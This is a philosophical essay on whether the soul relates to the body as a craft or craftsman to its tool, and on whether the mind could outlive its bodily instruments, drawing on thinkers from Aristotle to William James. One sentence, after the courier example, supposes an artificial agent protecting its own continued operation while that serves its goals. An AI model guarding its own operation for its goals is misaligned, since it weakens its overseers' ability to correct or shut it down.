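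Crafts allow some change of tools. Carpenters replaced many of their handsaws with electric ones and were still carpenters, and Aristotle himself says that an axe may be bronze or iron. So his comparison allows a soul to have a body of different flesh, as long as that body can do the work. That requirement is still quite strict, since a dog's work includes following scents and reproducing.

Menn finds several reasons why Aristotle preferred the craft. One is that living things keep their shape and proportions while their material changes. A fire grows for as long as it has fuel, but a horse stops growing at roughly the normal size for its species. Aristotle thought only something that stays the same could keep growth within limits, and a craft stays the same while its materials change.

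Another reason is that a craftsman can follow his craft or ignore it. This did not trouble Plato, who was mainly interested in whether people use their bodies well or badly, but an oak has no virtues or vices. If a craftsman inside the oak decided each spring whether to make leaves, we would have to explain his decisions, and Aristotle thought this would turn natural science back into mythology. The craftsman would also have limbs, like the driver of a chariot, and something would have to move them. A craft has no limbs, so no further mover is needed.

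Aristotle also applies the craft comparison to feelings. Plato had held that motions in the body could spread into the soul and disturb it. Aristotle accepts that anger and fear involve motions, but places these motions in the body, perhaps around the heart. He says it is better to say that the man is angry by means of his soul than that the soul is angry, just as we wouldn't say that the soul weaves or builds. Perception was the hardest case for this view, because seeing a thing seems to affect the one who sees it. Aristotle compares perceiving with reading. Someone who looks at an alpha and then at a beta uses the same skill twice, and the skill does not become more like a beta.

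Aristotle also observed that some plants and insects go on living after being cut in two. He says that such a plant has one soul actually and many potentially. This is hard to reconcile with comparing the soul to a craftsman, because cutting a workshop in two would not produce a second craftsman. Comparing the soul to a craft perhaps fits better, since two apprentices can have the same craft.

### Whether a craft can use anything

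Saws are used by carpenters, not by carpentry itself, and it seems natural to say that carpenters use them because they have learned carpentry. So if a soul is like a craft, we may ask what has the craft and does the work. The obvious answer is the living body, which would mean that the body uses its own parts.

Menn considers a version of this objection and thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of the comparison. Aristotle compares the soul and body to a craft and its tools, not to a craft and the person who has learned it. On this view the carpenter's hands are among the tools of carpentry, and are special only because the craft moves them first. A flute needs a flautist because it cannot move itself in the way that makes music, but a living body has an inner source of movement, so it does not need another body to work it. Aristotle's main example is the male seed, which he thought shaped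 an embryo without further contact with the father, as if a craft had passed directly into its tools. His embryology is wrong, but it shows how he could picture a craft working without a craftsman.

This reply makes the inner craftsman unnecessary, but "use" now means much less than it does when a shoemaker uses his tools. A materialist could accept most of the reply. He could say that a living body has capacities that govern how its parts move, and that "the soul uses the body" is a grand way of saying so. Menn would object that nothing more basic than the soul exercises those capacities. To the materialist, though, Aristotle will still seem to be talking about "use" after removing the user from his account.

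Another difficulty is that Aristotle says the body exists for the soul's benefit, which fits a craftsman better than a craft. New chisels are good for a carpenter and his customers, but they don't seem to be good for carpentry. Aristotle can reply that the nutritive soul, the capacity by which a living thing feeds and grows, preserves that living thing and cannot exist without food. Unlike carpentry, which survives a shortage of wood, a horse's nutritive soul does not survive a long shortage of grass. To that extent, a soul can benefit from its body's work.

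Aristotle is not confident that the comparison applies to the intellect. He says that most of the soul is inseparable from the body, but some parts may be separable because they are not the actuality of any body. He also leaves open whether the soul is the actuality of the body as a sailor is of a ship. Menn thinks that the comparison with a craft starts to break down for the rational soul, where Aristotle has to recognise something more like an underlying craftsman. Aristotle's alternative works best for plants and animals and is least settled for the rational soul, which was Plato's main concern.

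### Campbell's defence of Plato

Campbell argues that Aristotle's complaint about flutes is unfair to Plato, even if it is fair to the Pythagoreans. Plato is certainly one of its targets, since Aristotle has just spent several pages on the *Timaeus*, and his talk of souls that clothe themselves in bodies recalls the *Republic*, where the soul of Thersites, the buffoon of the *Iliad*, clothes itself as a monkey. Christopher Shields suggests that such theories would let Richard Nixon's soul end up in a copy of Machiavelli's *The Prince*.

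Campbell replies that Plato does explain why souls have the bodies they have. In the *Timaeus*, gods design the human body with forethought for the soul. The liver helps reason to restrain the appetites, and the spleen is a sort of napkin that keeps the liver clean. The bodies of other animals also match their souls, because the gods have arranged reincarnation so that people choose their next bodies by the way they live. Agamemnon, who hates humanity, chooses to be an eagle, and extremely stupid people become shellfish.

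This seems to be a good answer for human bodies, because Aristotle said that his predecessors had left out the body, and Plato plainly hadn't. It is weaker for monkeys and shellfish, because Campbell accepts that these bodies do not help the soul with its proper activity. They suit the soul as a punishment suits a crime. Confinement in a room full of flutes might be a fitting punishment for a dishonest carpenter, but the flutes would not become his tools. Aristotle also compares the soul to carpentry, not to a carpenter, and a craft cannot be punished. Campbell shows that Plato's souls do not enter bodies at random, but Aristotle could still say that a human soul in a monkey's body is impossible, and not just unpleasant for the soul.

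Campbell describes Plato's view as a middle position. Plato had no worked-out vocabulary for saying whether a soul needs its body or merely happens to have one, so he called the body an instrument. On this view, the body suits the soul, but the soul can still hope to leave it for good. Similarly, a left-handed tailor can have scissors made for her hand and still give them up when she retires.

A worker who retires and puts down her scissors must have something else to do, or at least still exist without them. Plato thinks the soul has other work, because it can contemplate eternal truths without using a body. Aristotle thinks that feeding, growing and perceiving all need a body, but he isn't sure whether thinking does. They therefore disagree less about the intellect than the joke about flutes suggests, and much of their disagreement is about the soul's other activities.

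### Organs that make one another

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant thought that living things differ from machines because their parts produce and maintain one another. His example of a machine, in section 65, is a watch. One wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches. Its cause is a watchmaker outside it. Kant says that having parts that exist for the sake of one another is not enough to make something an organism, because that could be true of a tool as well.

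The *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the same book, adds a distinction between two kinds of purposiveness. A thing has external purposiveness if it serves something else as a means, as soil and water serve plants. Internal purposiveness belongs to the organisation of a living thing itself. Kant finds one case in which the two go together, the organisation of the two sexes for reproduction, because a mating pair forms an organising whole that is not a single body.

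A shoemaker only has to sharpen his knife and perhaps oil it. His hand puts food in his mouth, and his stomach and blood keep the hand alive. The hand can still be an instrument, since he cuts leather with it. But we cannot infer that whatever uses the hand could exist without the body, as the shoemaker could without his knife, because the user may itself be something the organs sustain.

Aristotle had noticed some of this. Menn explains that the nutritive soul differs from carpentry because its tools are parts of the body it is building. The body's heat turns food into blood, which continually renews the decaying organs. Neither the tools nor the "craft" could exist without the animal. Aristotle also thought that the nutritive soul produces offspring, so a horse's nutritive soul is something like an art of building horses that have the same art.

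Kant also doubts that a soul could explain how a body came to be organised. If the soul uses the body as its instrument, we have assumed an organised body rather than explained it. If the soul built the body, the body is a work of art and not a product of nature. Aristotle would reject the second half of this dilemma, because a builder that works from inside and cannot exist apart from what it builds is what he means by a nature. He has less to say against the first half, because on his account a horse gets its form from a parent that already has a living body. But Kant can't avoid starting with something organised either. He praises the naturalist Blumenbach for beginning his explanations with already organised matter, and he calls it contrary to reason to suppose that lifeless matter first organised itself.

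Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, applied the comparison to anatomy in detail. In *On the Usefulness of the Parts* he says that the body is the soul's instrument, and that animals have different parts because they have different souls. The lion, which is brave, has claws, while human beings, who are intelligent, have hands with which they can make any weapon they need. In another treatise he instead explains the soul by the body, arguing that the soul's capacities follow the body's mixture, or balance, of hot, cold, wet and dry.

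Both explanations can be right up to a point. A knife is made of steel because it has to cut, and how well it cuts depends on the steel. But Galen says that the soul's capacities vary with the mixture, which is as if a shoemaker became less skilful whenever his knife went blunt. This does not fit Plato's comparison of the soul to a craftsman, or Aristotle's comparison of it to a craft, since a blunt saw does not make the craft of carpentry any worse. It does fit Aristotle's example of the axe, whose soul would be its power to cut, because that power depends on the iron.

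## What can depend on an instrument: existence, activity and aims

Plato thought that a soul needs its body for learning, and Aristotle thought that most of the soul needs a body to exist at all. So when somebody says that an agent "needs" an instrument, we have to ask whether it needs the instrument for its existence, activity or aims.

### Three kinds of dependence

We can define each kind of dependence by asking what would happen without the instrument.

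- Dependence for existence: if the instrument were gone, the agent would not exist.
- Dependence for activity: if the instrument were gone, the agent would exist but could not do a certain thing.
- Dependence for aims: if the instrument were gone, the agent could not reach a certain aim (attainment), or if the instrument had never been there, the agent would have had different aims (origin).

By definition, an agent depends on an instrument for an activity only if the agent would still exist without the instrument. A dead man cannot play chess, but if that is because he no longer exists, it would be odd to say that he needed his heart for chess as well as for existing.

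An instrument is the origin of an aim only if it affects *which* aims an agent has. Hearts don't seem to do this. Without a heart a man would have had no aims, but if a mechanical pump had kept him alive instead, he would probably have wanted much the same things.

None of these kinds of dependence implies any of the others. In each of the following four cases, someone depends on a thing in only one way.

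A person can depend on an instrument only for his existence. Suppose a dying widower has put money in trust for his daughter's medical training. If his heart stops and death is the end of him, he will no longer exist, but the trust will still pay her fees. He therefore does not need his heart to achieve this aim, and his heart did not give him the aim either.

A woman who plays the violin to entertain her guests depends on the violin only for the activity of playing. Without it, she could still entertain them by singing, and she liked entertaining people before she owned a violin.

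A farmer wants the fire in his barn put out. He can't operate a fire engine, so he could do just as much if fire engines didn't exist, but without one he will lose the barn. He depends on the fire engine only for achieving his aim.

A girl decides to become a doctor because an uncle gives her a toy stethoscope. The toy doesn't work and she soon loses it, but she later qualifies as a doctor. Without it she would have chosen another career, so the toy was the origin of her aim but played no part in her achieving it.

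The table classifies six instruments of a living person. The violin belongs to a concert soloist, and the notebook belongs to a man with a poor memory who writes his appointments and plans in it.

| Instrument | Existence | Activity | Attainment of aims | Origin of aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | No | Yes: playing | Yes: a career as a soloist | Partly |
| Eye | No | Yes: seeing | Yes: becoming a pilot | Partly |
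| Heart | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, for most aims | Hardly at all |
| Brain | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, for most aims | Disputed |
| Gut that causes hunger | Yes, unless doctors feed him through a vein | Digesting, if they do | Yes: living on ordinary food | Yes: wanting to eat |
| Memory notebook | No | Yes: keeping track of plans | Yes: plans he would forget | Disputed |

The disputes about the heart and the brain are partly about what a person is. If a person is a living body, he needs a heart, or something that does its job, in order to exist. If he is a soul that can outlive his body, he needs a heart only for the things he does with his body. The same question about existence applies to the brain, but there is also the question of where our aims come from. A dualist may say that cravings come from the brain and considered aims from the soul, whereas a materialist will say that both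 come from the brain.

Suppose the notebook's owner reads "mend Anna's fence", which he had completely forgotten he meant to do. People who count the notebook as part of his memory will say he had this aim all along, while others will say he lost the aim and regained it by reading the note.

The gut is the least like an ordinary tool. A knife helps a shoemaker make shoes he already wanted to make, but a gut makes its owner want food and then digests it. Plato noticed something like this in the *Timaeus*, where, as Campbell explains, the gods gave us perception deliberately, but we have to eat only because they could not make us a less needy body. Campbell also points out that the soul needs the senses to restore an order that it lost by entering a body. So the body helps the soul with a task that it would not have had without a body.

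In an example from Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, the aim comes before the body. The huntress Atalanta wants honours that she thinks only a man can get, so she chooses to be reborn as a man.

### Butler's footnote

Joseph Butler separated existence from activity in a footnote to *Of a Future Life*, the first chapter of his *Analogy of Religion*. He says that "destruction of living powers" can mean either that a living being comes to an end, so that it can never perceive or act again, or that it loses the "means and instruments by which it is capable of its present life". He says that the loss of an eye is a destruction of living powers only in the second sense.

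He uses the word "present" to distinguish the two meanings, so he can grant that death destroys our *present* powers of sensation without granting that it destroys us.

Butler also distinguishes between having a power and being able to exercise it now. A man who has fainted cannot reason until he wakes, but he has not lost his power of reason. Similarly, a violinist whose violin is being repaired cannot play today, but she has kept her skill and could play if somebody lent her another. Butler says that a person who loses a limb likewise seems to keep his full power of moving, and could move as before if he had another limb.

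This suggests that we can roughly test what an agent has lost by replacing the instrument and seeing whether the activity returns. If a violinist has not played for forty years and a new violin does not help, she has lost something besides the instrument. The test isn't conclusive, because people can need practice with a replacement even when their old ability is intact. For example, a man with a new artificial leg may fall often at first.

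In another footnote Butler divides the question of a future life into three: whether death destroys the living agent, whether it destroys his present powers of reflection, and whether it interrupts his use of them. He argues that if we have no reason to think that death interrupts our thinking, we have less reason to think that it destroys our power to think, and less still to think that it destroys us.

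We cannot tell from these distinctions which kind of loss death is. The eye is an easy case because the man can still tell us afterwards that he cannot see. When he dies, we stop hearing from him whether he has ceased to exist or has only lost his means of talking to us. Butler uses the distinction to argue that we probably survive death, but someone who thinks death is the end can accept the distinction and reject only Butler's further claim that we have no reason to think a living being can ever entirely lose its powers.

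### Needing a body only at the beginning

About seven centuries before Butler, Ibn Sīnā, the Persian philosopher known in Europe as Avicenna (980–1037), drew a distinction close to the one between existence and activity. In *The Cure*, he says that a thing's first perfection makes it the kind of thing it is, as a sword's shape makes it a sword. Its second perfections are the things it does, such as cutting, and a sword that has never cut anything is still a sword.

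Ibn Sīnā defines the soul as the first perfection of a natural body that has organs and performs the activities of life. This is close to Aristotle's definition of the soul as a first actuality, but he adds that a perfection need not be a form. A form exists in its matter, whereas a captain perfects a ship without being its form. The definition therefore allows the soul to exist apart from its body.

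Even so, Ibn Sīnā thought that a soul needs a body to begin existing. Philosophy Now's *Do You Need Any Body* explains that, for him, a soul becomes the particular soul it is through its close tie to one body, so our souls did not exist before our bodies. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, he denied reincarnation because a soul's association and experiences with a given body make it permanently an individual.

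Ibn Sīnā also thought that the soul is immortal. Dastagir (1997), in *A Study of Avicenna's Concept of the Soul*, notes that this seems to conflict with his Aristotelian definition of the soul. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish needing a body to begin existing from needing one to continue existing. A bell needs a mould to be cast but is unharmed when the mould is broken, whereas a tent needs its poles for as long as it stands. In Ibn Sīnā's account, the soul depends on its body as the bell depends on the mould.

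This removes the contradiction, but it gives us no reason to think that souls are more like bells than like tents. Ibn Sīnā's best-known thought experiment might seem to supply one. Alpina explains in *The Soul of, the Soul in Itself, and the Flying Man Experiment* that Ibn Sīnā investigates the soul as the source of the activities we observe in bodies, but also asks a question that goes beyond Aristotle's psychology. In the thought experiment, Ibn Sīnā asks us to imagine a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in a void, with his sight veiled and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Ibn Sīnā says that the man would not doubt that he existed, but would not affirm that he had limbs, a heart or a brain. From this, Ibn Sīnā infers that the man's self is not his body.

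But the man could be sure that he exists without being sure of something he needs in order to exist. A small child can be sure that the lights are on without having heard of the power station they depend on. Even if the experiment showed that the self is distinct from the body, it would not follow that the self could outlast the body, since a flame is distinct from its candle but goes out when the wax runs out.

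Ibn Sīnā thought that the soul also needs the body to learn. The senses supply it with particular things, such as individual people, and the intellect compares these and sets aside their accidental features until it has the general concept of a human being. Hasse (2001), in *Avicenna on Abstraction*, reports that Ibn Sīnā compared the senses to a riding animal, which is no longer useful once its rider reaches his destination. Similarly, the soul no longer needs the senses once it has the concepts for further reasoning, and it returns to them only if it needs to acquire another concept.

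The comparison of the body to a riding animal illustrates how a soul can still need its body to reach its aims after it no longer needs the body to exist. A rider whose horse dies halfway may survive but never reach his destination. Similarly, if a child died in infancy, her soul would presumably go on existing without most of the knowledge that it needed a body to acquire. The comparison does not fit the soul's origin, because a rider exists before he mounts, while on Ibn Sīnā's view a soul does not exist before its body.

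Butler views the senses in much the same way, comparing them to the carriages, levers and scaffolds that builders use. He says that once the senses have brought in our ideas, we can reflect on those ideas without the senses. He even suggests that our relation to our sense organs may be the only natural hindrance to a higher state of reflection. An instrument can enable one activity and prevent another, as a plaster cast helps a broken leg to heal but stops the patient from bending his knee.

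### The musician who gives up his lyre

Plotinus compares a wise man's care for his body to a musician's care for his lyre. The musician looks after the lyre as long as he can use it. When it fails, he gets another or gives up playing, because he now has a different craft that does not need a lyre. He leaves the lyre beside him and sings without it. Plotinus adds that the lyre was still worth giving to the musician, because he has often found it useful.

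Losing the lyre ends the musician's playing, but not his existence or even his music. Nor does it frustrate him, because he has taken up another aim and no longer wants to play. Ibn Sīnā's rider, by contrast, stops needing his animal because he has reached his aim.

Plotinus does not think that the wise man's happiness depends on his body, even while he has it. The wise man attends to everything except his highest good as he might move house, without expecting to become any happier. Perhaps Plotinus means that the body was useful for becoming wise, or for the lesser tasks of a life in a body.

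The comparison is weak because a musician who sings without a lyre still uses his lungs and throat. It shows only that he can do without an instrument outside his body, which nobody doubted. Plotinus, like Plato, Ibn Sīnā and Butler, needs the soul to do something without using any organ, such as contemplate.

### Organisms and machines

So far each user has been able to stop using its instrument and carry on. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that living things were not like this. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that an organism exists only by using its organs, and that its first aim is to go on existing. We can set the argument out as follows:

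1. An organism constantly loses material and has to replace it.
2. It replaces this material by using its organs, for instance by feeding and breathing.
3. So an organism exists only by being active.
4. The first aim of its activity is to go on existing.
5. So an organism's existence, activity and aims cannot come apart as a machine's can.

A tractor can sit idle in a barn all winter and still be a tractor in the spring, but a cow kept there without food would die. Ploughing is the farmer's aim, not the tractor's. Ibn Sīnā's sword is like the tractor, because it keeps its shape whether or not it cuts anything. Feeding is one of a cow's second perfections, but without it the cow would soon lose its first perfection.

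This also weakens Butler's example of sleep, which he used to show that powers can exist when nobody is exercising them. A sleeping man may not be reasoning, but his heart is beating and his lungs are working, and he would not wake up if they stopped for long. So sleep shows only that a living thing can suspend some of its activities.

Butler also refused to compare our deaths with the withering of plants, because plants lack the powers of perception and action that he was asking about. But an oak stays alive by using its roots and leaves, as we do by using our organs. If we need our organs for the same reason that an oak needs its leaves, the comparison is relevant to whether we can exist without them. Butler would answer that we cannot infer anything from a plant's life about whether a perceiver can outlive his body.

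Tardigrades are a problem for the claim that an organism exists only by being active. These tiny animals can dry out almost completely and stop nearly all activity, and some have revived years later when they got wet. A defender of Jonas could say that a dried tardigrade is not alive but only able to live again. Still, it seems to be the same tardigrade and to have existed the whole time. The claim should probably be only that an organism cannot go without activity for long, except in states that suspend its need for it.

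The claim that a living thing's first aim is to go on existing is more doubtful. When Pacific salmon return to their rivers to breed, they stop feeding, swim upstream, spawn and die. If we can tell a salmon's aims from what its body and behaviour achieve, then breeding seems to come before survival. If having an aim requires wanting something, it isn't clear that a salmon aims to go on existing at all, and an oak surely doesn't. Growing roots keeps an oak alive for a while, but a thing can have features that preserve it without wanting anything, as a dam does.

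Jonas could reply that an oak keeps itself alive, whereas a dam does not keep itself standing. This difference may explain why things can go well or badly for an oak but not for a dam. But something can be good for an oak without the oak aiming at it.

### Dying for a cause

People have aims in the full sense, and some die for them. Suppose the secret police arrest a resistance courier who does not believe in an afterlife, and promise to release her if she names the group's other members. She refuses and they shoot her, but the others escape and the group succeeds.

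The courier achieved her aim, although she no longer exists. The same is true of the widower who paid for his daughter's training. But the widower would have died anyway, whereas the courier could have continued to exist and chose not to, because she thought something else was more important. So continuing to exist was not her first aim, if "first" means the one she cared about most.

Jonas's defenders could say that survival comes "first" in the sense that other aims depend on it. The courier could not have joined the resistance if she had not been eating and breathing for years. This is true, but it does not make survival her main aim. A student has to learn the alphabet before she can read *War and Peace*, but she may not care much about the alphabet.

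They could also say that the courier was still trying to preserve life, since she died to protect her friends. This seems right, but her aim was to keep her friends alive, while Jonas attributes to an organism the aim of continuing its own existence. People can also die for a cause without protecting anybody. For example, an unbeliever might die because he will not profess a faith he thinks false.

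A better version of Jonas's view is about where aims come from. Perhaps nothing would matter to a being that had never needed anything and had nothing to lose. The courier's commitment to her cause might then depend on her being a living thing that hunger and fear can affect. Her dying for the cause doesn't refute this, because an aim can go against the thing it came from. But her case doesn't support the view either, and it seems hard to test on living people, because they all need things.

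In one sense the courier's aims do not outlast her, because if she no longer exists, she no longer wants anything. The cause and the effect of her silence remain, and her friends still care about the cause. She wanted the group to succeed, and it did, so a person's aim can be attained even if she no longer exists.

A martyr who expects to go to heaven, by contrast, does not think she is giving up her existence, so her choice doesn't show that she ranks anything above it. She sees herself as more like Plotinus's musician, who puts down his lyre and goes on singing.

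Before her arrest, the courier may have taken great care to stay alive because the group needed her. If so, her survival served her aim much as a tool would. She gave it up when staying alive would have defeated that aim. An artificial agent could in principle treat its own continued operation the same way, protecting it only while that served its goals.

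## Brain damage and the argument that the mind outlives its instruments

We can't infer from Butler's distinction between ceasing to exist and losing our instruments which happens at death, but he thought we could get a good idea from experience. In *Of a Future Life*, he considers what people can lose while alive and argues that they will probably survive losing the rest at death.

### Butler's argument

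We can set the argument out as follows:

1. People lose limbs and senses and remain the same agents.
2. We see with our eyes in the same way as we see with glasses, and we move things with our arms in the same way as we move them with a pole.
3. So our eyes and limbs are related to us as a microscope and a staff are.
4. The destruction of a microscope or a staff gives us no reason to expect the destruction of its user.
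5. So the destruction of our eyes and limbs gives us no reason to expect our own.
6. We have no reason to think that anything else that death destroys is related to us in a different way.
7. So death gives us no reason to expect our own destruction.

This only removes a reason for thinking that death is the end. To show that we will probably survive, Butler adds a presumption that things go on as they are unless we have reason to expect a change. He says we rely on the same presumption when we expect the world to carry on tomorrow as it did today.

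Butler has evidence for line 1 besides missing limbs. A grown man was once a very small child, and his body has been wearing away and renewing itself ever since, so he may already have lost all the matter he started with. Butler concludes that the man is not that matter. He doesn't say what the man is, because he wants the argument to work whether the living agent is material or immaterial. He says that, as far as experience shows, the agent might be no bigger than one of the solid particles that make up matter, which he thought no natural power could break up.

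Butler supports line 2 partly with dreams. A dreamer sees things vividly with his eyes shut, so Butler infers that the power of seeing is not in the eyes. He says only that our sense organs prepare objects and convey them towards the perceiving power as far as anyone can trace the process, and he admits that nobody has traced it all the way.

Scientists have since traced the path of sight further. Glasses pass light to the eye, and the eye passes signals to the brain, but nobody has found anything beyond the brain that receives them. Butler's example of dreams also supports his argument less than he hoped, because a dreamer still uses his brain even though he has stopped using his eyes.

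Butler has another argument, taken from Samuel Clarke, that does not depend on tools. He argues that consciousness is single and indivisible, since it makes no sense to say that half of my awareness of myself is here and half there. Whatever is conscious must therefore be indivisible too, and something without parts cannot break into pieces. But a thing with parts can have a power that does not divide among them. It would be odd to say that half of a bridge's ability to carry a lorry across a river is on each bank, yet engineers can take the bridge apart.

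People objected that these arguments would make animals immortal as well. Butler accepts this and says it is no difficulty, because we do not know what capacities animals may have, and many human beings die in infancy before they have used their reason. His answer is consistent, but a reader who cannot believe that animals are immortal has to find a fault in one of the premises.

### Skipping every meal

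In an essay on Butler, first published in the *Hibbert Journal* and reprinted in *Religion, philosophy and psychical research*, the philosopher C. D. Broad objects that we can skip any one meal without starving, but it does not follow that we can skip them all. Similarly, a man may survive the loss of any one part of his body, provided he keeps enough of the others.

Butler tried to answer a similar objection. He says that we have lost our bodies gradually before and will lose them all at once when we die, but that this difference proves nothing. However, a body that loses matter gradually also replaces it. A theatre company can replace all its actors over twenty years and remain the same company, but it ends if they all resign at once and nobody takes their places.

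A lost leg does not grow back, so Butler can say that in this case, at least, nothing replaced it. But the man who lost it still had a heart and a brain. Butler's cases all involve people who kept most of what a person needs to live, because those are the only people we can ask.

Broad also attacks the presumption that things continue. A candle can go out without anyone blowing it out, because a flame lasts only as long as something feeds it, but a boulder stays where it is until something moves it. Butler compares living powers to boulders when he says that we have no more reason to think a living being ever loses its powers than to think a stone ever acquires them. Butler might answer that we have reason to expect the flame to end because we can see the candle running out of wax, but we can also see that a man's brain gets no blood once his heart has stopped.

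Broad's third objection is that the brain, unlike the eye, seems to be a condition of the mind's existence. A man who loses an eye is still there to complain about it, but when a heavy blow to the head knocks him out, nobody is there to complain until his brain recovers. The brain is the obvious exception to line 6 of the argument, according to which we have no reason to think we are related to anything else differently from how we are related to our eyes and limbs.

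Butler has an argument that bears on brain damage, though he does not discuss the brain by name. Some people with fatal diseases keep their memory, reason and affections until they die. Butler asks why we should think a disease destroys these powers in the last minute if it has grown severe enough to kill without affecting them at any stage.

The reason is that such diseases spare the brain until the end. If a flood rises through a house whose fuse box is halfway up the stairs, the lights stay fully bright until the water reaches the box, and then they all go out together. Their brightness until then does not show that they were safe from the flood.

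Butler also treats the evidence unevenly. He says that the effects of body and mind on each other give us no reason to think the mind will perish with the body, but that a disease that doesn't affect the mind gives us some reason to think the mind will survive. If a clear-headed death from heart failure is evidence for survival, ten years of dementia should be evidence against it.

### The weaver's last coat

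Plato's *Phaedo* already contains a difficulty for arguments like Butler's, raised by Cebes, a friend who talks with Socrates on the day Socrates dies. Cebes imagines someone arguing that an old weaver who has died must still exist somewhere, because his coat is in good condition and a man lasts longer than a coat. Cebes calls this nonsense, because the weaver wove and wore out many coats but died before the last one wore out. In the same way, a soul might be much tougher than a body and wear out many bodies, but still perish before its last one.

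Cebes adds that a soul may wear out many bodies in a single lifetime, because the body keeps wasting away and the soul keeps reweaving it. Butler inferred from the same fact that we can do without our bodies, but Cebes infers only that we have outlasted some of the matter in them, which is also true of a weaver who is about to die.

Cebes grants almost everything a defender of the tool-user analogy could want. The weaver is distinct from his coats, can take them off and is more durable than they are, but he still dies. So even if the soul uses the body as an instrument, it doesn't follow that the soul survives the body's death, let alone that it lives for ever. Instead of offering a better comparison, Socrates argues that the soul brings life to whatever it enters and therefore cannot admit death.

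Butler would say that Cebes has described a possibility but given us no reason to expect it. David Hume tried to supply a reason in *Of the Immortality of the Soul*, published posthumously in 1777. He observes that mind and body are both weak in infancy, strong in manhood and in decline in old age. He argues that if every change we have seen in one thing comes with a proportionate change in another, we should expect the complete dissolution of the first to come with the complete dissolution of the second.

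Hume and Butler both argue from analogy, and both use sleep as an example. Butler says that we survive sleep, so a power can stop working without ceasing to exist. Hume says that sleep is a small change in the body yet almost extinguishes the mind, so we should expect a much larger change to extinguish it completely.

Hume's argument is better because it takes account of how much the mind changes when the body does, but it is not conclusive. As a telephone line gets worse, the voice on it grows fainter, and when the line is cut the voice stops, but the woman speaking is unharmed. If damage to the brain is like damage to the line, the mind could be intact however impaired the person seems.

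### The craftsman with a faulty tool

In the first book of *On the Soul* (408b), Aristotle argues that old age leaves the intellect itself unaffected. He says that an old man who could get the right kind of eye would see as well as a young man, because old age, like drunkenness or illness, impairs what the soul works through rather than the soul itself. Thinking declines for the same reason, because some other inward part decays.

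He was roughly right about eyes. When a surgeon replaces an old woman's clouded lens, she can often read small print again, so the clouding had not damaged her ability to make sense of what she saw. But this shows only that whatever does the seeing is behind the lens. A materialist would expect the same result, because her brain was working well all along.

Aristotle goes on in the same passage to give up much of what the defence was supposed to protect. He says that loving, hating and remembering belong to the composite of soul and body, not to the mind, so memory and love cease when the body decays. On this view, something in a man may survive his death, but it will not remember or love his widow.

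Descartes used the same defence more ambitiously. Pierre Gassendi, a French priest who leaned towards materialism, objected that the mind seems to grow and weaken along with the body, and challenged him to prove that thick fumes in the brain could never disturb his thinking. In *Objections V and Replies*, Descartes admits that a mind works less well in an infant's body and that wine can slow it down. He says this shows only that the mind uses the body as an instrument while the two are joined. To conclude more than this, he argues, would be like saying that a craftsman gets his knowledge of his craft from the good condition of his tools, because he works badly with a faulty one.

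Descartes is right that this would be a bad argument. His example shows that a craftsman can do poor work while his skill is undiminished. It doesn't show that the skill is undiminished in any particular case. With real craftsmen, we find that out in other ways. A carpenter with a bad saw can tell us what is wrong with it, explain how he would make the cut with a better one, and make the cut if we lend him one.

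A man with advanced dementia cannot explain how he would do a sum if his brain were working, and he may not know that anything is wrong. Descartes could reply that the mind needs the brain to explain and to notice, as long as the two are joined. But the more abilities he says depend on the brain, the less the mind, which is the craftsman in the analogy, can know by itself. If a carpenter could not describe a joint, picture one or recognise a bad one without his saw, we would begin to suspect that the knowledge was in the saw.

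Memory is an awkward case for Descartes. Gassendi doubted that a mind is always thinking, since he found it hard to see how anyone could think in the womb or in a deep sleep. Descartes answered that we do think then but don't remember it. He held that a mind joined to a body can remember its past thoughts only by applying itself to traces of them in the brain, and that an infant's brain is poorly suited to receiving these traces. This explains why a stroke can take away a person's memories. But the traces rot with the brain, so the mind will need another way of remembering after death, which Descartes does not identify here.

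Gassendi also pointed out that Descartes had never been without a body, so he had never had a thought while separated from one. We know that a carpenter can exist without his saw because we have seen carpenters without their saws, but nobody has observed a mind without a brain.

### A brain that transmits thought

In his lecture *Human Immortality*, published in 1898, William James accepts all the materialist's evidence and tries to show that the mind could still survive death. He asks his audience to accept without reservation that thought is a function of the brain. He mentions, for instance, that different areas of the brain are active when we think of things seen and things heard. Then he asks what kind of function this is.

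James accepts that if the brain produces thought as a kettle produces steam, thought must end when the brain does, but he says there are other kinds of function. The trigger of a crossbow releases a string that is already under tension. Coloured glass transmits light from another source, letting some of it through and changing its colour. The keys of an organ let air escape through one pipe or another, but they do not make the air. James suggests that the brain may similarly transmit a consciousness that already exists, giving it the limited form we know as an individual human mind.

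James suggests that the brain is a barrier that rises and falls, which would explain why thinking varies with the state of the brain. The barrier is low when we are alert, so a great deal of consciousness gets through, and high when we are asleep. When the brain decays, that stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but in his view its source remains and the consciousness may continue there.

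J. M. E. McTaggart, in *Some dogmas of religion*, illustrated the argument with a man shut up in a house, who can see the sky only because the windows are transparent. It would be rash to conclude that, without glass to look through, he could not see the sky if he walked outside.

This refutes any argument that moves directly from "we need a brain to think while we are in a body" to "we could never think without one", but it gives us no reason to suppose that the mind is like the man in the house. We know that the man could see the sky from outside because we have been outside ourselves. If everybody had always lived behind glass, and people saw less whenever a window cracked, it would be reasonable to wonder whether seeing depended on the glass.

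James thought the production view faced the same difficulty. Science in the strict sense, he says, finds only that brain activity and consciousness vary together. We have some idea how a kettle produces steam, but nobody has any idea how a brain produces consciousness, so a materialist who asks how brains transmit it must also explain how they produce it. This argument still has some force, since philosophers continue to disagree about why brain activity should come with experience at all.

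But two theories can be equally mysterious without being equally probable. If a bicycle is missing and we do not know how anyone could have broken the lock, "a thief took it" and "a ghost took it" both leave the lock unexplained, but a thief is more likely. The transmission theory also requires a source of consciousness outside the brain, and brain damage provides no independent evidence for one.

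Keith Augustine and Yonatan Fishman raise a related objection in *The Dualist's Dilemma* (2015). If a mind can exist and think without a brain, we would expect it to keep at least some of its abilities when the brain is badly damaged. A dualist can accept this prediction, which seems to fail, or add that the mind needs the brain for all of its abilities until death and for none of them afterwards. The second option fits the evidence only because the dualist has adjusted the theory to fit it.

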